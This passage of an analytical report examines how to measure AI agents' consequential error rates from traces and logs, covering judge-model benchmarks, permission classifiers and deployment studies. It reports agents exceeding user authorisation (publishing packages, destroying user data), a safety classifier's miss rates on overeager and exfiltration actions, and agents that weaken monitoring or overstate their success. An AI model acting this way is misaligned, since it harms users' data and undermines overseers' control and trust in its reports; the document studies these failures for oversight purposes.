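- If analysts open a ticket whenever they spot an error in a trace, the lists overlap too much. With 24 shared errors instead of 12, the simple estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is too low.
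- If developers kill an agent that is deleting the wrong table, the trace may vanish while the developer files a ticket to restore the data. The overlap is then too small. With six shared errors, the estimate is 200, which is too high.

An analyst needs three lists to test for this, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*. They must also be able to match entries across the lists, which is hard when the agent and the developer share a database login.

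A random sample avoids the independence problem because random choice makes the second source independent of the first by design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combined hospitals' reports of returning breast cancer with a check of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. A company could do the same with its database audit log. Suppose the log lists 50,000 changes by agents, and trace analysis has already found 40 errors among them. Reviewers check a random 5,000 changes and find nine errors, five of them new. Five new errors in a tenth of the log suggest about 50 in the whole log, so the estimated total is 40 + 5 / 0.1 = 90, with a standard error of about 21.

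This misses any agent actions that the audit log doesn't record, such as deleting local files or clicking buttons on someone else's website. Reviewers also have to draw the sample after the trace analysis is finished, so that neither affects the other.

Public lists of incidents can't replace either source. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed agent failures, warns that its counts don't estimate how often failures happen, because they depend on who publishes and leave out the runs where nothing went wrong. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance advises against calculating side-effect frequencies from voluntary reports and recommends the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

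### Which gaps more data would close

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) separates two problems that are easy to confuse. One is having too few observations. The other is that the observations, however many there are, fit more than one answer. Repeating the calculations with ten times as much data of the same kind shows which gap is which:

| Gap | Range now | Range with ten times the data | What closes it |
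|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 10,000 sampled calls | 0 to 300 per million | 0 to 30 per million | A larger random sample |
| Specificity measured on 10,000 ordinary calls | 0 to nearly 1,300 per million | about 360 to 860 per million | More human labels |
| Wrong target invisible to the judge | No limit | No limit | A field for the target, or an outcome record |
| 30% of deletions with unknown environment | 0.5% to 4.9% | 0.5% to 4.9% | A field for the target |
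| 1% of calls with unknown outcome | 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.1% to 1.1% | An outcome record |
| Calls missing from the log | No limit | No limit | A second, independent source |

The second row includes only the uncertainty about specificity. A company with a tight budget should look at the lower rows first, because reading more traces won't reduce the uncertainty in those rows.

A new field can narrow the range even if it doesn't cover every call. If the harness had recorded the target for 2,700 of the 3,000 unknown deletions, 400 might have been in production, with 25 errors, and 2,300 in test, with two. That would leave 300 unknown deletions with three errors. The production error rate would then be between 45 / 1,697 and 48 / 1,403, narrowing the range from 0.5%–4.9% to 2.7%–3.4%.

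## Experiments on diagnosing agent failures from traces

The judge model's accuracy, taken as given in the calculations above, depends partly on what the trace contains. Researchers can measure how much by giving a model two traces of the same run, one with fewer fields. The run and the correct answer stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the missing fields.

These experiments distinguish detection, which is deciding whether a run failed, from localization, which is finding the step where the failure began. A trace that is good enough for one task can be useless for the other.

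### A fault that shows up several steps later

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated 312 traces from scripted workflows, 96 clean and 216 faulty. In each workflow, an agent system has to update one ticket, document or order and check the result. The trace includes a registry that maps short references to records, much as an environment variable maps to a database address. A faulty run goes like this:

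1. One component, such as the planner or the memory, picks a reference that is valid but belongs to the wrong record.
2. Several ordinary steps follow.
3. A later step looks up the reference in the registry and gets the wrong record.
4. The update tool changes that record and reports success.
5. A verifier compares the final state with the expected one and reports a failure.

Up to step 4, this closely resembles the invented deletion example, where `DATABASE_URL` was a valid reference to the wrong database and the delete succeeded. The developer had no verifier.

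The faulty traces come in 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, the same wrong update and the same final failure, but the wrong reference enters at a different step in each. Five models read the traces and reported whether there was a fault, what type it was and where it began. They were Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six versions of each trace

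Each model received six versions of every trace. The detection score, F1, combines misses and false alarms, and 100% means neither occurred. The ranges run from the worst model to the best.

| Version | What it contains | Detection (F1) | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answer key | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Step types, statuses, links between steps, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
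| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Fields with a direct equivalent in the OpenTelemetry conventions | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same set of fields, in this test | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Structural | Order, types and statuses of steps, and the links between them | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Content-redacted | Every step, with inputs, outputs and tool details blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |

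An accuracy of 0.5% means that one of the 216 faults was diagnosed correctly. With the OpenTelemetry-compatible version, 99.0% of the models' answers named the update to the wrong record instead of the step that chose the wrong reference. The benchmark marks that answer wrong, but E counts the action that did the damage, so the update is the right action to count. An analyst with such a trace could count the error without knowing whether it began in the planner, the memory or somewhere else. The origin matters for fixing the problem. It also matters for comparing two releases of an agent, because some of the bad references may come from a tool that didn't change between them.

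The detection scores are less impressive than they look because 216 of the 312 traces are faulty. Labeling every trace faulty would give an F1 of 81.8%, about the same as the worst model's score on the structural version. The 96 clean traces are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, a model that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, or roughly 30,000 per million clean traces.

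### Removing one group of fields at a time

Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time from 216 of the traces, 144 of which were faulty, to find out which fields mattered. The table covers six of the groups.

| Group removed | What it holds | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content | The reference that the component chose, and its kind | 0% |
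| Registry and provenance | The map from references to records, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between steps | Parents, dependencies and the sources of memories | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs and state | Arguments, results and changes to memory | 81.2–100% |
| Verifier evidence | Expected and actual values | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Status codes and exception text | 41.0–100% |

The zero for decision content partly results from the benchmark's design. Without that content, the two traces in a pair are identical, so no reader could be right about more than half of the traces. The models scored below half because 98.1% of their answers named the later step that looked up the reference.

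The seventh group is identity, meaning which component acted and what kind of step it was. With only identity, decision content, provenance and verifier evidence, the models found the right step in 86.1% to 100% of cases. Removing identity from that set lowered the range to 5.6% to 61.8%. Extra fields sometimes lowered accuracy, and four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and state as with the full trace.

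In the invented deletion, the decision content is the command with `DATABASE_URL` in it, and the provenance is the address that the variable held. Even with tool details on, a Claude Code log would contain the command but not the address that made it wrong.

A small follow-up tested a different fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. On 25 faulty traces, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 92% of the time when everything was visible, but never when the decision content was hidden. Even then, it recognised nearly all the failures.

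### Traces that fit two explanations

Some traces don't contain enough evidence to identify a single cause, and a judge should then decline to name one. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of traces whose failures had different causes. They removed every field that differed, so the model received identical text for both, and they instructed the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases.

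When the remaining trace was sparse, no model named a cause. When it still had many fields, none of which separated the two causes, the results varied widely:

| Model | Named a cause anyway | With a prompt to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

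The stricter prompt also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that had enough evidence, 34.0% instead of 24.3%. A company that uses a judge model to sort errors by cause could run the same kind of test on its own logs by taking a few cases with known causes, deleting the field that determines the cause, and checking whether the judge still names one. If it does, some of the causes in the company's breakdown are invented, and long, detailed traces may be the worst affected.

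### How far these results reach

The traces are synthetic, and nearly all contain the same family of fault. A second set of 216 traces gave similar results, but it came from the same generator.

The 0.5% figure also reflects the cautious selection of fields that the two compatible versions share, not a limit of OpenTelemetry itself. A trace with all the opt-in content switched on might well include the reference that the agent chose. Real traces can also contain less than the test versions. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, identical workflows can leave different telemetry depending on the model provider and framework, and some combinations may lose the token counts.

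The verifier is a bigger limitation, because every faulty trace contains a step that compares the result with the right answer and reports a mismatch, and most real runs have no such step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on finished traces without giving the detectors the outcome. The detectors included language-model judges, rule-based checks and statistical methods. They were scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector scored 0.850 on 376 coding runs and 0.665 on 660 runs of the customer-service benchmark tau-bench.

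Even the better score may not apply to consequential errors. On the coding runs, adding information about dependencies between steps raised the score by 0.147 after a simple adjustment for run length. The gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues used a more flexible adjustment, so it may have reflected only differences in run length. A detector that relies on run length would probably miss a deletion that takes 31 seconds.

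Errors are also harder for live monitors to detect when few steps follow them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares two sets of failing runs at the same false-alarm budget. The detection rate was 0.57 in the set where a median of eight steps followed the fault and 0.38 in the set where the median was four. In the invented run, only the closing message follows the delete.

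A verifier would help, but verifiers make mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that public benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% were scored wrongly. In most of these cases the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken.

### Failures with human labels

Three collections of real failed runs have human labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) released Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) released TraceElephant in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark and a diagnostic tool of the same name in *AgentRx*.

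| | Who&When | TraceElephant | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 184 | 220 | 170 |
| Source | 127 multi-agent systems | Two multi-agent systems and one coding agent | 11 settings, including customer service and cloud incidents |
| Who labelled them | Three experts on AI agents | Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging multi-agent systems | Three annotators |
| Initial agreement | Each expert was unsure of 15–30% of their labels | 0.72 for the component, 0.64 for the step | 0.89, on 30 runs |
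| Judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Exact step found | 14.2% | 30.3% | 36.4–82.5%, depending on the setting |

The agreement scores for TraceElephant and AgentRx adjust for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. AgentRx includes runs from Who&When, so the three collections aren't independent tests.

TraceElephant is the experiment that varies what the trace contains. Its full traces include each agent's inputs and outputs, the task and the system's configuration. With these traces, a GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Those figures fell to 56% and 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 54% and 17% with only the outputs. Chen and colleagues also examined the Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, and concluded that in at least 21% of the 184 cases a developer couldn't reliably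 find the cause from the log. By default, OpenTelemetry traces contain neither inputs nor outputs.

TraceElephant also gave its judge the correct answer to the task or the test outcome. Without that information, the judge's accuracy at identifying the exact step where the failure occurred fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting a judge rerun part of the task to test its diagnosis raised accuracy to 33.3%, but a deletion in production can't be rerun this way.

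Newer models haven't obviously improved on this. Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant traces, and the models found the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. The comparison is rough because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters. When they blanked out the content, every model scored zero, which supports the synthetic results showing that content is needed.

Barke and colleagues tried giving the judge better evidence. Their checker turns tool definitions, company policies and earlier steps into rules, then tests each step against them. For example, if an agent says that 11 T-shirts are available, the checker counts the T-shirts in the list the agent received. On customer-service runs, this raised accuracy at identifying the failed step from 29.9% to 42.7%. It made little difference on cloud incidents, where a plain judge already scored 80.2% on runs with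 a median of only three steps. The cost rose from about $0.05 to $0.18 per run.

The tool did not help with unclear requests. The annotators attributed a third of the customer-service failures to missing information from the user, and the judge never identified that cause, with or without the extra evidence. This is a bad sign for error rates, which depend on knowing what the user wanted.

### Which step gets the blame

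A score for finding the "exact step" depends on how that step is defined. Who&When uses the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and if a later component was supposed to catch the mistake, the missed check counts as the error. In the invented deletion, the Who&When definition points to the delete command, while the TraceElephant definition could point to the permission prompt if the developer's review counts as a check.

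The number of errors also depends on how an error is defined. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in 44 runs of a web and file agent and found 295, although each run had only one critical failure. Most of those failures were probably harmless, but an analyst who counted all of them would report nearly seven times as many errors as one who counted only critical failures.

People also disagree when they use the same definition. In *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators initially agreed on the root-cause step in 85.8% of 204 failed runs by computer-use agents, recorded with screenshots. High benchmark scores may also come from shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues that could give away the answer in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, and scoring problems in two other benchmarks.

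Labels that are often wrong for individual runs can still produce a useful ranking of agents. In the part of Who&When that comes from one hand-built system, all three judging methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they often blamed the wrong agent in a particular run. This can help a team decide what to fix first, but it doesn't help much in estimating r, because the collection contains only failed runs.

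### From failures to consequential errors

All three human-labelled collections leave out successful runs, so they can't be used to estimate the specificity that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs. Most of the failures they include are also failures to finish a task, such as a wrong answer to a research question. These failures may harm no one, while an agent that finishes its task may still cause harm by deleting something in the process.

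*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 841 errors marked on individual spans. TRAIL comes closer to measuring consequences because each error has an impact level of low, medium or high. But the runs come from research questions and coding benchmarks, so no customer's data was at stake.

Counting consequential errors takes three kinds of judgement, and each needs different evidence:

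| Judgement | Evidence that it needs | In the invented deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Did something go wrong? | A comparison of the result with what the user wanted | The request to clear staging, and proof that production lost rows |
| Where did it start? | The decision, who made it and what its references meant | The delete command and the address in `DATABASE_URL` |
| How bad was it? | The system affected, the state before the action and later changes | The last backup, and any orders that arrived afterwards |

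Evidence that improves one judgement may not help with another. For example, recording the value of `DATABASE_URL` would show where the deletion went wrong, but not whether the company had a backup.

### Judging permission from a trace

Several recent experiments test whether an agent went beyond what the user allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) used judges that read the whole run and evidence about the final state of a mock environment. On a validation sample, they agreed with a human reviewer 97% of the time about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. The paper warns that the boundary can be ambiguous and describes a case where the judge considered something within scope but the human did not.

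Agreement rates can overstate a judge's accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a rule-based check agreed on whether the tool results supported the agent's answer in 77.6% of 1,917 traces. After adjusting for chance, their agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If agents exceeded their authority in 3% of cases, a judge that never flagged a violation would be right 97% of the time.

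To make such judgements more consistent, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the judge list each change the agent made and name the instruction that covers it. In one example, the agent published a software package without any instruction that covered doing so. "Go ahead" counts as permission for what the agent has just proposed, but the agent's belief that the user is in a hurry doesn't. This method works only if the log includes the full conversation.

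*MasDrift* (2026) uses rules instead of a judge for some of this work. Annotators mark in advance which actions are off limits, and a program counts the calls to those actions, separating attempts from calls that took effect. An analyst could do the same with real logs if the company kept a list of forbidden actions and the log recorded refused calls.

An analyst can discover some breaches only by comparing traces from different runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes a scheduling agent that is allowed to see when someone is busy but not why. Two test runs use the same visible calendar and differ only in the hidden reason. The permission checks approve every action in both runs, but the agent offers slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other, so the private reason has influenced the result.

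All of this concerns what the user authorised. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a judge can identify from a trace which harness rule or mode allowed an action.

### Environment and reversibility

There also appears to be no published test of whether a judge can tell from a trace if an action reached production or staging. The closest is a prompt in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) that shows a model two transcripts and asks which came from a real environment and which from a simulated one, where another model wrote the tool results. That prompt doesn't test for production versus staging, because both are real environments in this sense.

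Research on reversibility mostly classifies actions before they run. *POLAR* (2026) compares its method with a baseline in which a judge labels each call "reversible" or "irreversible" from the tool's name and arguments alone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of reversible actions in a task as fixed by the task's tools before the run begins. Neither approach accounts for backups.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what recovery depends on. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited it too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The paper found a similar problem with databases, where dropping a table to undo its creation also deletes any rows added since. If the company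 in the invented case discovered the deletion the next morning and restored its whole database from a backup, it would lose the orders placed overnight. The consequences of undoing an action therefore depend partly on events after the trace ends.

The researchers also checked whether the MCP hints about risky tools could stand in for a reversibility field. Translated to a five-level scale, the hints differed from a registry's labels for 118 of 481 tools. The registry isn't a reliable standard, because its labels are drafts that the researchers made with AI help. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 matched the registry, and nearly all the others were rated harder to undo. An analyst would therefore sort the same log differently depending on whether they used the registry's labels or the reviewed ones, even before considering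 whether a backup existed.

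## Error and risk rates measured from deployment logs

Anthropic and several independent groups have computed error and risk rates from the logs of agents doing real work. They mostly used judge models to label the logs, because the logs had no field for what they wanted to count. Labeling mistakes can distort these rates, but the choice of which calls or sessions to label often distorts them more.

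### A million tool calls from Anthropic's API

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that Claude made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it judged each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

Claude did the labelling. It scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and it could answer "not inferable" where the context didn't settle a question. The main results were:

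- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The last figure, about 8,000 calls, counts irreversible actions whether or not they were mistakes, so it includes correct emails as well as any sent to the wrong customer. If one in 1,000 of those actions were a mistake (a rate invented for illustration), there would be eight irreversible errors per million tool calls. The 0.8% could also be too high if Claude marked some reversible calls as irreversible. If it did so for 0.4% of reversible calls, they would make up about half of the 8,000.

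Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, because privacy rules keep its staff from reading customers' calls. Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, when a moderation program checks a message, the input contains a person's words although no person is steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although they leave out people who review the agent's work afterwards in a system that Anthropic doesn't see.

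Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action reached a live system. It doesn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. If the hypothetical deletion had been in the sample, Claude would have seen the request to clear staging and a delete against `DATABASE_URL`. It would probably have given the call a low risk score, since emptying a test database harms nobody.

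The measured rate also depends on whether the unit is a call or a session. One irreversible action is 1% of the calls in a coding session with 100 tool calls, while a final email is 25% of the calls in a customer-service session with four. A random sample of calls gives the coding session 25 times the weight of the customer-service session. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its sample, nearly half of which was software engineering.

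### Interruptions and approvals

Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, so it could count how often users interrupted the agent. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They probably interrupt more because they have stopped checking each step in advance. Treating interruptions as errors would therefore make the agent appear to get worse as its user gains experience.

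Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, because they already had enough help to go on alone.

Refused permission requests look like a better signal because each refusal concerns a particular action, but they have become rare. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that the agent was asking for fewer bad things or that users were reading less carefully.

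An experiment in the August post favours the second explanation. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Developers on real projects may do better, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Even so, an "accept" logged with the user as its source shows that a person clicked, which is weak evidence that they wanted the action.

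A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, so they have no prompts for users to refuse. A refusal rate omits these sessions, although an unwanted command is more likely to take effect in them.

### The accuracy of the automatic permission check

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a judge model that reads each risky call before it runs. Harmless calls, such as file reads, skip it. The rest go through a fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, and the second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested the whole pipeline on sets of actions from different sources:

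| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 52 overeager actions are the most relevant to consequential errors, and there are so few because somebody has to notice and label each one. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test set therefore excludes errors that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

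In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

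From the first two results, an analyst can estimate how many blocked calls are real errors. If 626 of every million calls an agent attempts are consequential errors, the rate from the earlier correction example, the classifier would block about 520 of them and about 4,000 harmless calls, so nearly nine in ten blocks would be false alarms. Cowork's `classifier_verdict` field makes blocks easy to count, but the total would mostly reflect how readily the classifier blocks harmless calls.

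Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial by the classifier, and considers this evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, a session with 25 tool calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful block. Coding sessions are often longer. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) covers a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 with 761 million model calls, about 58 per session, and nearly one tool execution per model call. Anthropic has changed its classifier since the March tests, and Gusto's traffic may differ from Anthropic's, so the denials at Gusto may not all be mistaken, but the 10% figure doesn't show how many were.

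The classifier's miss rate varies with the test. It missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with paid testers and, after improvements, 7% of synthetic attacks created by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had already flagged

The August post also gives the developer figure closest to a consequential-error rate. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on harm and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

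Together, the scales cover both parts of the definition, departure from what the user wanted and material harm. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't be applied to all sessions. If the pipeline flags one session in 1,000 (an invented figure), 6.3% of flagged sessions is 63 harmful sessions per million. Unflagged sessions could easily add more. If one in 10,000 of them were harmful, that would add about 100 per million.

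The comparison between the two modes also depends on the pipeline. Suppose 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto-mode sessions each include 63 harmful ones, and the pipeline flags all of them. Suppose it also flags 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto-mode sessions, perhaps because it tends to flag sessions with blocked commands. Harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions (63 of 1,000) and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions (63 of 2,625), even though the modes are equally safe. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of a real advantage. The experiment with testers makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than habitual clicking, but the flagged sessions don't establish by how much.

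The grades also have the same limits as the transcripts. A model would probably grade the invented deletion as a routine clean-up unless the developer complained later in the same session.

### Sessions that developers made public

Outside researchers can't sample Anthropic's traffic, so they study sessions that developers have published. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had exported 14,789 of these chat histories as files with the tool SpecStory and committed them to public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that developers record with the tool Entire.io and agree to make public.

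Both routes favour early adopters and open-source work and leave out private and company projects, where an agent is more likely to have access to a live customer database. Developers may also be reluctant to publish sessions in which they lost data. These biases would make severe errors look rarer than they are.

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what a developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. They used GPT-5.4 in three passes:

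1. The model read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations. It found 29,896.
2. It checked whether the quotations supported each claim, which left 16,118.
3. It labelled the form, cause, damage and resolution of each remaining episode.

The damage labels come closest to a consequential-error rate. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes (0.07%), or one for every 1,870 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse.

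One of the 11 concerned a login service. The developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent's configuration change recreated the user pool, which stores user accounts. The harm is in the record because the developer later returned to the same session and complained that the change had destroyed existing user data. The invented developer read that staging was empty and had no reason to complain, so Tang and colleagues' method would have found no episode there.

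The count of 11 hard-to-reverse episodes could be wrong for other reasons too. The model couldn't observe the damage in 0.91% of episodes, about 147. If all of those were hard to reverse, the total would be 158, or one for every 130 sessions. To test the judge, two people labelled 100 random episodes. The judge matched their agreed answer on severity 64% of the time, while the two people had matched each other 71% of the time before discussing their differences. A random sample of 100 episodes has about a 93% chance of containing none of the 11, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises severe damage. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, but that limit is nearly thirty times the original 0.07%.

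Other parts of the validation went better. Two experts judged 93% of 200 sampled episodes to be genuine. They also rated how well the method found the episodes in which the developer had objected, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2 across 30 sessions.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the later, larger release of that dataset, with almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its output, through corrections, rejections or failure reports, on 50.2% of prompts. Much of this is ordinary steering, so the figure is not an error rate. A judge model rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, with an average of 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of sessions had failed completely and gone unrecorded, the average would be 65.9.

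Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite for the same product, with clarifying questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2%. The difference may come from the user populations, how each team counted questions, or both.

The dataset also links sessions to commits, so part of the result doesn't depend on a judge. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, on each repository before and after a commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people. Agent error rates are rarely reported alongside a human rate like this. However, the two groups of commits may differ in the kind of code involved, and a weakness causes harm only if someone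 exploits it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, shows how much a rate can vary between populations. Transluce used the same two judges on transcripts from SWE-chat and from its own staff's coding agents. One judge checked for agents that overstated their success, and the other for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission.

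| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 transcripts | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstated success | 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Several differences could explain the gap, including the models, the tasks and the instructions that Transluce's staff give their agents. Neither column is a reliable guide to how a bank's agents behave. The three independent studies all draw on SWE-chat, so they aren't three separate confirmations.

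### Whether judge models make new fields unnecessary

These studies produced their rates without a standard field for approval, target environment or reversibility, so there is a fairly strong case that such fields aren't worth the trouble.

A judge can apply a question that nobody had thought of when the log was written. Anthropic could score a million old calls for risk, while a new field would cover only future calls from customers who adopted it. A judge can also read any format, so SWE-chat can cover eight widely used coding agents without their developers having to agree on field names. Fields can be wrong or misleading, as the deployment label is when an agent on a laptop reaches production, but a judge can check what the command does. Anthropic's classifier considers the contents of a script that the agent wrote, not just the command that runs it. Judges aren't obviously less consistent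 than people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on damage severity 68% of the time, close to the 71% for two human experts. A company can also relabel its old logs as models improve.

This argument is mostly right about identifying what the user wanted. The conversation records that better than any field could, and asking developers to state their intent in a form before each command would soon produce the same careless answers as permission prompts. However, Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' output, probably because the agent's own account influenced its decision.

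The argument fails for facts that the log never recorded. Tang and colleagues discarded 13,778 candidate episodes in their second pass, 35.7% of them because the log might have omitted something the agent did, such as a file edit outside the chat. Another 8.7% depended on facts about the project that weren't in the log. The judge couldn't determine the cause in 26.9% of the episodes they kept, and they suggest recording snapshots of the project's state to help with this.

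Across the studies, the judges had to infer most of what an error analyst needs:

| Fact | Anthropic's API calls | Anthropic's flagged sessions | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and executed action | Request inferred from context; execution unknown | Inferred, with a score for how explicitly the user asked | Inferred from the developer's objection |
| Permission state | Safeguards and human involvement inferred | Sessions grouped by permission mode | Not labelled, apart from broken instructions |
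| Target environment | Missing | Inferred as part of the harm score | Place of damage inferred |
| Reversibility | Inferred | Inferred as part of the harm score | Inferred as part of the damage label |

Access is a separate obstacle, because a judge needs the prompts and commands, which are often private. Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customer calls behind their rates. A field with a value such as "production, approved by a person, backup ten minutes old" contains no customer text, so a company could give an auditor those values for every call without sharing any prompts.

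Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the developer's checks. In the API study, Claude labelled Claude's actions and Anthropic validated the labels. The comparison of 6.3% and 2.4% comes from Anthropic's post announcing that auto mode would become the default. Outside companies contributed to that post, but they worked on planted commands and synthetic attacks, not on the grades for customers' sessions. The grades aren't necessarily wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how many harmful sessions the model missed.

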